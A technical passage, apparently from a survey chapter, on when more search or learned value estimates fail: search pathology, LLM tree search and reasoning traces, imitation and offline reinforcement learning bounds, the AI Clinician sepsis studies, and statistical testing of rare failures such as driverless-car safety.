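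A search can also avoid the problem if it reaches definite results along the way, because an exact result has no error to pass up the tree. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013; first appeared in 1985) compared two evaluators in the same program. Deeper search made decisions worse with the evaluator that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised wins at many levels.

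More search can also make the decisions of Monte Carlo tree search worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games in which they could set how often an inferior move throws away a win. When every inferior move threw away the win, more search eventually made decisions worse in all their experiments, regardless of the evaluator or settings. When about half did, the effect almost vanished. Chess has positions of both kinds. In 40–50% of those they sampled, more than nine-tenths of the alternatives to the best move changed the likely result.

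They also proved that this can happen even with a perfect evaluator, provided the search explores all moves almost equally, because it averages over the positions it reaches. Suppose each position has two moves, and every inferior move gives up the win. Two moves into the game, all the positions below the winning first move are still wins for the first player, compared with half of those below the losing one. Six moves in, the shares are 69% and 66%. A small search therefore finds a clear difference between the two first moves, while a large one averages over deep positions where the difference has nearly disappeared. AlphaZero's search avoids much of this by concentrating on promising moves, but that concentration also kept KataGo from finding the refutations.

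### Language models that search too much

Tree search for language models usually has no opponent. The model proposes several next steps in a solution, a learned value estimate scores them, and the search extends the ones that look best. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, tested what happens when such a search gets a larger budget. They used two sets of problems, GSM8K, which contains school mathematics, and Game24, in which the solver must combine four numbers to make 24. They compared an AlphaZero-style search with their own method, ReSCALE:

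| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero-style | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search scored about three percentage points lower when it used more than twice as many tokens. At the larger budget, it was hardly better than a much simpler method that generated 32 separate answers and picked the one with the highest estimated value. The simpler method scored 53.4% with about a fifth of the tokens. The drop on Game24 is small enough that it may come from the choice of settings.

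In the failed searches, most visits had gone to a few early favourites. A larger search budget made the imbalance worse, and the program then chose the step with the most visits. ReSCALE uses a rule called sequential halving instead. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, it runs one simulation for each candidate and drops the worse half. The remaining four get two simulations each, and the better two of those get four each. ReSCALE also adds random noise to the candidates' scores so that the search doesn't always start from the same favourites. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

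The repair changes how the search allocates its budget but doesn't change the value estimate. That may explain why the gain from the largest budget was only half a point on GSM8K. If the estimate overrates a certain kind of wrong step, a fairer search will still favor it. The base model, Llama2-7B, dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to today's systems. But the study does show that the search rule alone can produce a falling curve, since the model and its training were the same in both columns.

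### Search that the model writes but doesn't use

Many recent language models search by writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The chain may compare several options and follow each one for several steps. A longer chain amounts to more search only if its later steps affect the decision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, examined this in a game where players try to place four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They held a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. They used another language model to turn each trace into a tree of the moves considered in it.

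Models that considered more moves won more games, and one model won more with its reasoning effort set to high rather than medium. But the benefit came from considering more first moves. After the researchers controlled for the number of first moves, how far ahead a model looked made no measurable difference to its win rate.

They then compared two ways of predicting the chosen move from the tree. One scored the positions at the ends of all the written lines and worked backwards by minimax. The other scored only the position right after each first move. This shallow rule predicted the moves better for every model. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, it was the shallow rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. In an earlier study of people playing the same game, the full search predicted moves better.

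This comparison depends on the researchers' own formula for scoring positions, so they also ran an experiment that doesn't use it. For three models, they deleted parts of the reasoning and had the model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move, along with the final conclusion, changed the choice in 32–60% of cases. When they restored only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5–4.5% of cases. Restoring the deeper lines as well lowered this to 2.1–3.7%. The reasoning therefore mattered, but the deeper lines added almost nothing. However, some of the shallow paragraphs may have contained a verdict that the model had reached through the deeper lines.

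Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations. A model may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or it may have learned to judge moves by visible threats. It may also be right to ignore its deeper lines if it often loses track of the board after a few imagined moves. Relying on shallow lines would then be a sensible response to a poor model of the game, much as the bound for learned models favours an intermediate depth. The study covers a single game, and developers of closed models publish only summaries of the models' reasoning, so the strongest models may behave differently.

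### Which errors search repairs

Search can correct a large error in KataGo's estimate. The adversary that tricked KataGo into passing won almost every game against the network alone, which estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5% when it was about 1%. At eight visits per move, the same adversary won 15% of its games. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88% at eight visits, but only 8% at 16, and neither version could exploit KataGo at 32. The error was as large as in the cyclic attack, but it was easy to correct because the refutation was one move away and ended the game, so a very small search replaced the network's estimate with the actual result.

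Search also deals well with errors that vary from one position to the next, because they tend to average out and search can compare neighbouring positions. This is probably why search adds hundreds of rating points in ordinary games of chess and Go, where most mistakes are tactical and their consequences appear within a few moves.

More search is much less effective at correcting an error shared by all the positions it can reach. The cyclic positions share such an error. In addition, the capture comes after a long delay and the network assigns low probability to the refuting moves, so each additional visit is likely to go to another position with the same error. An adversary can also steer the agent into such positions far more often than they would occur by chance.

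Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend that developers plot an agent's performance against its search budget before deploying it. This takes little effort and would reveal lookahead pathology and the falling accuracy on GSM8K, but it would not have revealed the fault in KataGo, whose rating against other versions of itself rises with every increase in search.

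## Whether the estimate holds when conditions change

KataGo lost because an opponent led it into positions that its training had hardly covered. An agent can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. For example, a delivery robot that learned by copying a careful driver has few examples of how to get back from the edge of the pavement. The environment may also change after training, or someone may change the goal or the rules.

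Suppose a new school opens near the bridge, and the chance of a crowd rises from 20% to 60%. The bridge's true value falls from 8 to 6.2, below the road's 7, but a robot that doesn't update its estimates keeps taking the bridge. A change of goal can have the same effect. If crowds stay at 20% but customers start refusing late deliveries, which then pay nothing, the bridge's value falls to 6.92, also below the road's.

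A planning robot with an outdated model makes the same mistakes, but its developer can correct one probability or reward, and every later plan will reflect the change. A stored action value combines all the probabilities and rewards in a single number, so a robot that relies on stored values has to relearn them. Supporters of search therefore expect planning to adapt better, if someone notices the change. Supporters of shortcuts expect a network trained on varied enough data to have learned patterns that still apply.

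### How one mistake leads to others

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded situation as a separate example and trains the policy to predict what the expert did. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Averaged over the situations the expert visits, the copy $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

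$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Over $T$ steps with an error of $\varepsilon$ per step, the chance that the copy departs from the expert at some point is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, it may be in a situation the expert never reached and its training did not cover, and it may incur the maximum loss at every step. With an error of 0.001 and 100 steps, the chance of departing is at most 0.1 and the total loss is at most 100, and multiplying them gives a bound of 10. If the loss grew only in proportion to the length of the task, it would be about 0.1.

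A simple case reaches the bound. Since $\varepsilon$ is an average over steps, all the error may fall on the first step. A robot that takes a wrong turn at that step in 10% of its runs, and never finds its way back, loses 10 on average. If the errors are spread evenly over the 100 steps, it loses about 4.9.

### Training in the situations the agent reaches

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developer first trains a policy to imitate an expert. The developer then lets the policy act, asks the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, adds the answers to the data and trains a new policy on everything. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce and what the expert would do in them.

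If the policy's error is $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover at a cost of 1, the bound for the same figures is 0.1. When a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ may be as large as 100, and the bound is 10 again. DAgger also needs enough rounds of training, and at least one available policy has to do well on all the situations it collects.

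Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a track floating in space. With ordinary imitation, more laps by the human expert didn't help, because the laps were so similar that they rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner with access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the policy that copied it often got stuck when it ended up right next to an obstacle. DAgger's policy encountered such situations in training and learned to get free.

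The Mario experiment is a form of amortized planning, and its expert is a program that researchers can query any number of times. A human expert's time costs more. Without a good simulator, a half-trained policy in a car or a hospital would also have to make real mistakes before anyone could correct them. Miłosz and colleagues also trained their chess network on positions it reached itself, but they used the results of its games instead of an expert's answers.

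### When the quadratic growth disappears

For years, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary imitation can do much better than the bound suggests. They studied training with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use. For $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, it minimises

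$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

and so penalises the policy heavily for giving a low probability to something the expert did.

Their proof looks at whole runs. Until the copy first disagrees with a deterministic expert, it has visited only situations that the expert could also have reached by the same actions. The probability of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. If total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the expected loss is at most $R$ times that probability. The older analysis added up the errors of $T$ separate steps to limit the chance of a disagreement. Foster and colleagues limited it directly, and found that the loss is at most

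$$\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear. If there is a reward at every step, $R$ grows with $T$ and so does the bound, but only in proportion.

A copy with an error of 0.001 per step can still lose 10 units of reward over 100 steps. The new result is about how much data is needed to avoid this loss. If a task with a reward at every step becomes twice as long, keeping the loss the same takes twice as many demonstrations under the new analysis, compared with four times as many under the older one.

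The result requires that one of the available policies match the expert exactly and that the learner use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. If the learner uses a separate policy for each step, or if the expert chooses partly at random, the number of demonstrations may still have to grow with the square of the length of the task. The researchers also point out that interaction may have practical benefits their theory doesn't capture. The racing game may be an example, since its learner was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image and probably couldn't reproduce a person's steering exactly.

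### Continuous actions

An agent that learns to steer by copying an expert will almost always get the angle slightly wrong, whereas one that copies chess moves can match the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors like those in steering can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, a deviation of 0.001 becomes about 14 after 100 steps.

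This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves, and even when the expert and the copy both respond smoothly. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, so they can't be used to determine which one the learner is in. Corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both but would fail to copy the expert. Because the cause is missing information, the problem also affects reinforcement learning from recorded data.

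The proof doesn't cover policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Both reduced the growth of errors in a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, although doing nothing worked better there than any learned policy. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid exponential growth of errors in the worst case.

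*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites this result as its reason for studying changes to how the robot acts and how developers collect data. But the result is a worst case. When Foster and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, they found no increase in relative loss as the task got longer.

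### Learning from records

An agent that only imitates people is unlikely to do much better than they do. Offline reinforcement learning is meant to improve on their performance. It learns action values from a fixed set of records, then picks the highest-valued actions, including some that the people in the records rarely or never took.

Learning only from records makes the winner's curse described earlier much worse, because the agent can't try an overrated action and correct its estimate. If the records don't include an action in some state, the network estimates that action's value from other cases, and the learner then relies on the highest estimates. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

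Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared an ordinary reinforcement-learning method with imitation and with their own method, CQL. The table gives some of their results. A higher score is better, and an expert scores about 100:

| Simulated robot and source of the records | Ordinary method | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah, expert | −1.9 | 107.0 | 104.8 |
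| Walker, average policy and expert | 1.9 | 11.3 | 98.7 |
| Walker, random policy and expert | 0.8 | 0.7 | 91.1 |
| Ant in a large maze, partial routes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |

The ordinary method failed even with an expert's records, although simply imitating the expert worked. Imitation did badly when the records mixed good and bad behaviour, because it copied both.

### What coverage means

Researchers measure coverage by comparing how often a policy visits each state and action with how often they appear in the data. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the first frequency and $\mu(s,a)$ the second. The coverage constant is the largest ratio between them:

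$$C = \max_{s,a}\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If the bridge makes up 2% of the records but 20% of the new policy's decisions, the ratio is 10, and if it never appears in the records, the ratio is infinite. The strict version of the condition, called concentrability, requires a finite limit on $C$ for every policy the agent could follow.

The constant limits how much the average error can grow between the data and use. If $e(s,a)$ is the estimate's error, then

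$$\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,e(s,a)^2 \le C\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,e(s,a)^2$$

If $C = 10$ and the root-mean-square error on the data is 0.01, the root-mean-square error in use is at most about 0.032. If $C$ is infinite, the error measured on the data puts no limit on the error in use.

### Pessimistic estimates

CQL responds to poor coverage by lowering the values of actions that the data don't support. In each state, it minimises

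$$\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\bigr]$$

Here $\mu$ is a way of choosing actions that favours those with high current estimates, $y(s,a)$ is the usual learning target, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first part lowers high estimates and raises the estimates for actions in the records. The second part keeps the estimates close to the records.

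Suppose 10% of the records at the robot's fork are for the bridge and 90% are for the road, with targets of 8 and 7. If $\mu$ puts all its weight on the bridge, the estimates that minimize the loss are $8 - 9\alpha$ for the bridge and $7 + \alpha$ for the road. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimates are 7.55 and 7.05, and the robot crosses the bridge. With $\alpha = 0.2$, they are 6.2 and 7.2, and it takes the road. The stronger penalty would protect the robot if the few recorded crossings had been lucky, but if the bridge really is worth 8, the robot gets 1 unit less per trip.

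Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the agent's policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. Less penalty is needed when there is more data. An earlier version without the term that raises recorded actions gives a lower limit on the value of each action, but it tends to underestimate values too much, according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

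Pessimism helps with actions missing from the records, but not with changes in the world since the records were made. If every recorded crossing took place before the school opened, the bridge's estimated value may be out of date even though the records cover it very well.

### Why good coverage may not be enough

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that good coverage and a suitable network don't guarantee a good policy. In their theorem, the coverage constant is at most 16, and the learner only has to choose between two candidate value functions. For every possible policy, one of the two gives the correct action values. Even so, any algorithm may need a number of records at least proportional to $S^{1/3}$, where $S$ is the number of states. With fewer, its loss can be a fixed share of the most that any policy could lose.

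For a billion states, the cube root is only 1,000, but for the black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels mentioned earlier, it is about $2^{3{,}333}$, far more records than anyone could collect.

The difficulty arises because the records include states that the agent can never reach in the real system, which the researchers call over-coverage. These states create misleading patterns, so the learner can't tell which of several possible systems produced its data, even though the best action differs between them. A second theorem covers records that come only from policies someone could really have followed. Even then, the number of records needed may grow with the number of states, or else exponentially with the coverage constant or the effective horizon.

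Stronger assumptions remove the problem, such as completeness, which means that applying the Bellman equation to any candidate value function gives another candidate. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer set of candidates can violate this condition more severely, so a larger network may not help. Interaction can also remove the problem. Foster and colleagues note that under the conditions of their first theorem, known methods succeed if the learner can run a simulator from the states in its data.

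These theorems describe specially built cases, and CQL's scores show that learning from records can work well. But the theorems mean that good coverage and a suitable network don't guarantee a good policy.

### Chess with unfamiliar positions and rules

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how a searchless network performs when the game changes. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the best move in ChessBench positions. They removed all 2.5 million positions, out of about 528 million, in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour, so the network never saw such positions in training. Nothing in the program forced its moves to be legal.

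| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

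The network's knowledge of how the pieces move clearly carried over to new positions. In the unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, all with a piece that was shielding its own king. The quality of its moves held up less well. Part of the drop comes from the test, since a starting position has many reasonable moves and the network may choose a good one that Stockfish doesn't rank first. But on the boards crowded with knights, its move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time.

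Whole games test the network on positions that its own moves produce. In Chess960, the usual pieces start in shuffled order behind the pawns. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network played 500 games of each variant against five search-based engines weakened to the lowest five of Stockfish's 21 skill levels. It also played on Lichess.

| Game | Legal moves | Place among six programs | Lichess rating | Share of Lichess players it outranked |
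|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 1550 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 1571 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 1178 | 8.4% |

The network's rating fell by about 240 points relative to the average of the same five engines when it moved from standard chess to Chess960. The effect of the shuffled pieces may be larger, because a full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side. On Lichess, the network's results differed little between the two games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the change hurts them too, while an engine searches the same way from any starting position.

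In Horde, the network won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) Nobody had trained it for Black's goal, but capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess as well, so its learned preferences still helped to some extent.

The search-based engines also had to be adapted for Horde. Ordinary Stockfish can't play it because Black's aim is no longer checkmate, so the researchers used a version with the variant's rules built in. Search adapts well to a change once someone has programmed that change into the system.

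A network that nearly always makes legal moves can still fail in many games. If errors were independent, a network that makes legal moves 99.36% of the time would attempt at least one illegal move in about 23% of 40-move games. At the rate measured in Horde, it would do so in about 81%. The tested network is also a weak player, far below the 2895 Lichess rating of the best ChessBench agent, and a stronger network might adapt better.

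### Treating sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make blood pressure fall and organs fail. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, which tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. An agent can't experiment freely on patients, so a developer using reinforcement learning has to start from medical records.

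In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician. They used the records of about 17,000 intensive-care stays and sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. Every four hours, the system could choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was positive if the patient survived for 90 days and negative if the patient died. With so few states, a computer could solve the Bellman equation for the model estimated from the records. On average, the resulting policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had.

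The researchers then had to estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody had followed. This is called off-policy evaluation. One common method gives each recorded patient $i$ a weight

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the doctors' estimated behaviour. The value of the new policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Suppose the new policy recommends a certain dose at each of two steps, and doctors give that dose half the time. A patient who received it both times has a weight of 4, to stand in for similar patients who were treated differently. A patient who received another dose at either step has a weight of zero.

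By this method, the AI Clinician's policy appeared better than the doctors'. In a second set of records, from about 79,000 stays at other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations.

Critics doubted that the records could support this conclusion. Over many steps, very few patients receive exactly the recommended treatment. If doctors chose the recommended dose 70% of the time at each of 18 steps, only about 0.16% of patients would match throughout, or five or six in a test group of 3,400. The weights can also be very uneven. The effective number of patients is

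$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

so a group with one patient of weight 100 and 99 patients of weight 1 is worth only about four equally weighted patients.

Doctors also act on things the records leave out, and more data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. They may give large doses to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest. Those patients die more often, which makes the large doses appear harmful. The comparison of mortality has the same weakness because the patients who received unusual doses may have been the sickest. In the terms of the first section, the 750 states aren't Markov if they omit something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. In 2018, Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned that a treatment policy can look better than it is because of how researchers summarise a patient's history, small effective samples and hidden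 causes like these. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's advice for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned sensible treatment.

The developers had excluded treatments that doctors had rarely tried in similar patients, and had chosen among 500 candidate models using a cautious lower estimate of each one's value. Both steps reduce the winner's curse, but neither removes hidden causes. In 2022, members of the team compared how often the system and doctors made four kinds of hazardous decision. The system made three kinds less often than the doctors did, and there was no significant difference in the fourth. The team members then changed the reward to discourage such decisions and retrained the system. This work addresses some of the concern about odd recommendations, but the comparison still used stored records.

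In 2025, a team led by Alexandre Kalimouttou studied a narrower decision in sepsis treatment, using reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to start vasopressin in patients already receiving another vasopressor. In records from other hospitals, patients whose treatment resembled the rule died less often. A patient's actual treatment is more likely to match a rule about one timing decision than a rule about a long series of doses, but unrecorded factors can still affect the comparison. The rule recommended vasopressin for most patients, although fewer than a third had received it, so many of its recommendations were for patients whom doctors had chosen to treat differently.

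None of these studies randomly assigned patients to treatment with or without the system's advice. Random assignment would balance the hidden causes between the two groups and test the policy in the conditions that its own recommendations create. A trial would still cover only the hospitals and the period in which it took place. The AI Clinician learned from patients treated at a single Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and the patients and usual care may differ elsewhere or today.

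## Whether rare failures can be found before deployment

A treatment policy can fail because new patients differ from the recorded ones. A learned estimate can also be wrong even when nothing has changed since training, if the outcome that matters most is rare.

Suppose a safe action always pays 1. A risky action pays 1.1, but once in 1,000 tries, on average, it also loses 1,000. Its true value is $1.1 - 1 = 0.1$, so it is much the worse choice. After 500 tries, the chance that an agent has seen no loss is

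$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

If the agent has seen no losses after 500 tries, its average result is 1.1, and a greedy agent takes the risky action. If it has seen exactly one loss, the average is −0.9. The estimate can't be close to 0.1 at that point, because each loss lowers it by 2.

An agent that averages all its results will probably rank the two actions correctly eventually, since the chance of having seen no loss after 3,000 tries is only 5%. But many learning rules give more weight to recent results. With the Q-learning rule from the first section and $\alpha = 0.1$, one loss lowers the estimate by 100, and each later try without a loss closes a tenth of the gap. After 66 such tries, the estimate is above 1 again. An agent that keeps trying the risky action through exploration will therefore rank the two actions wrongly about 94% of the time, however long it trains.

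### Learning from losses that rarely occur

A developer with a simulator can make a rare failure happen more often, then correct for the increased frequency. Jordan Frank, Shie Mannor and Doina Precup proposed a reinforcement-learning method of this kind in 2008. *FIRE* (2022) applies the idea to edge computing, where services run on machines near their users and must sometimes move when equipment fails.

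In the example, the simulator could produce the loss in 10% of tries instead of 0.1%. The agent multiplies each result by an importance weight, which is the true probability of what happened divided by its probability in the simulator. The weight is $0.001/0.1 = 0.01$ for a loss and $0.999/0.9 = 1.11$ otherwise. The average weighted result is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times (-998.9) + 0.9 \times 1.11 \times 1.1 \approx 0.1$$

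which is the correct value. After 500 tries the standard error, the typical size of the random error, is 0.15 instead of 1.41. The agent can then tell almost every time that the risky action is worth less than 1. In Q-learning, the weight multiplies the correction that the agent makes after each step.

The method works only if the developer knows that the loss exists and how often it occurs. If the developer believes the loss happens once in 10,000 tries, the estimate is 1.0 and the two actions look equally good.

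Another approach is to have the agent maximise conditional value at risk, which is the average of its worst outcomes, for instance the worst 1%. For the risky action, losses make up a tenth of that 1%, so the average is about −99, against 1 for the safe action. The agent therefore avoids the risky action even if a higher reward makes it better on average. But the agent still has to learn this average from experience. If it has seen 500 tries and no loss, the worst 1% is five results of 1.1, so it would prefer the risky action.

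### How many trials a test needs

The probability of failure from a given state is a state value. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) gives a reward of 1 for ending in failure and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the expected total reward equals the chance of failure. A network that learns this value from ordinary experience will have the same trouble with rare events as a network that learns any other value. Developers who can't prove that a system is safe therefore usually run it many times and count the failures.

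Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. Setting this to 5% gives

$$np = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$$

A developer who sees no failures in $n$ independent test runs can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below $3/n$. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three.

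After 1,000 safe crossings of the bridge, the delivery robot's developer can conclude only that collapses happen in fewer than 0.3% of crossings. With a penalty of 20,000 for a collapse, the bridge is better than the road only if it collapses less than once in 20,000 crossings. Showing that would take 60,000 crossings without a collapse.

Measuring a failure rate takes more trials than showing that it is below some limit. With $n$ trials and a true failure rate of $p$, the standard error of the observed rate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ as a share of the true rate. Reducing this to 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes 10 million trials at a rate of 1 in 100,000. For 95% confidence that the measured rate is within 10% of the true rate, a developer needs about 38 million trials.

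*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites targets of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one per billion flight hours for aircraft. By the rule of three, a robot could show with 95% confidence that it meets its target by handling 30,000 items without a mistake, but a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 340,000 years without a failure.

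### What driverless cars have shown so far

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation for driverless cars. American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. Measuring the fleet's own rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

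Waymo's published count of driverless miles reached 127 million in September 2025, a little under half of the required 275 million. Human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths on average over that distance, with a 25% chance of causing none. The rule of three, which applies only when there have been no deaths, no longer fits Waymo's record. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person died. The human rate counts every death regardless of blame, so Waymo's count must include this one, which raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

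Less severe crashes are more common than fatal ones, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it estimated human drivers would have over the same distance. This is good evidence about injuries and makes a lower death rate likely, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion.

The calculation also assumes that the fleet stays the same. Companies update their software often, and strictly speaking, the count restarts with each version. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) similarly says that if the developer replaces the model underlying a language-model agent, the agent's success rates must be measured again in new runs.

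### Importance sampling, step by step

Testers need far fewer runs if they use the same weights as the learning method above. Suppose a robot passes a stairwell in five steps. On each step it has a 10% chance of drifting towards the stairs, and it falls only if it drifts on all five. The true failure rate is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000, but the tester doesn't know this.

The tester first changes the simulator so that the robot drifts with probability 0.5 on each step. It now falls in 1 run out of 32. The tester carries out 10,000 runs and sees about 312 falls. Each fall was more likely in the simulator than in reality, by a factor of 5 on each of the five steps, so its weight is $(0.1/0.5)^5 = 0.00032$. Runs without a fall count as zero. The estimate is

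$$\frac{312 \times 0.00032}{10{,}000} \approx 0.00001$$

In general, if $p(y)$ is the real probability of a run $y$, $q(y)$ is its probability in the changed simulator, and $\Phi(y)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i)$$

This is correct on average provided that every failure that can really happen can also happen in the changed simulator.

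How precise the estimate is depends on two things, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate in a formula. If $r$ is the share of simulated runs that fail, the variance of the estimate relative to the square of the true rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right]$$

The first term is large if failures are still scarce in the simulator. In the second term, $D$ measures how unevenly the simulator has raised the probabilities of different failures. All falls have the same weight in the example, so $D$ is zero and the standard error is $\sqrt{31/10{,}000}$, or 5.6% of the true rate. Ordinary testing would need about 32 million runs to be as precise.

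### Multilevel splitting, step by step

Multilevel splitting leaves the probabilities alone and spends more runs on situations that are already close to failure. The tester defines a series of events $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_L$, each of which includes the next, with the failure itself as the last. Then

$$P(F_L) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_L \mid F_{L-1})$$

and each factor can be large enough to measure cheaply.

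For the robot, $F_1$ means drifting on the first step, $F_2$ means drifting on the first two, and so on. The tester starts 20,000 runs, and about 2,000 drift on the first step. The tester saves those 2,000 situations and starts 20,000 new runs from copies of them, and about a tenth of these drift on the second step. After five rounds the estimate is $0.1^5$. The 100,000 partial runs give a standard error of about 5% of the estimate, if the restarted runs are independent of each other.

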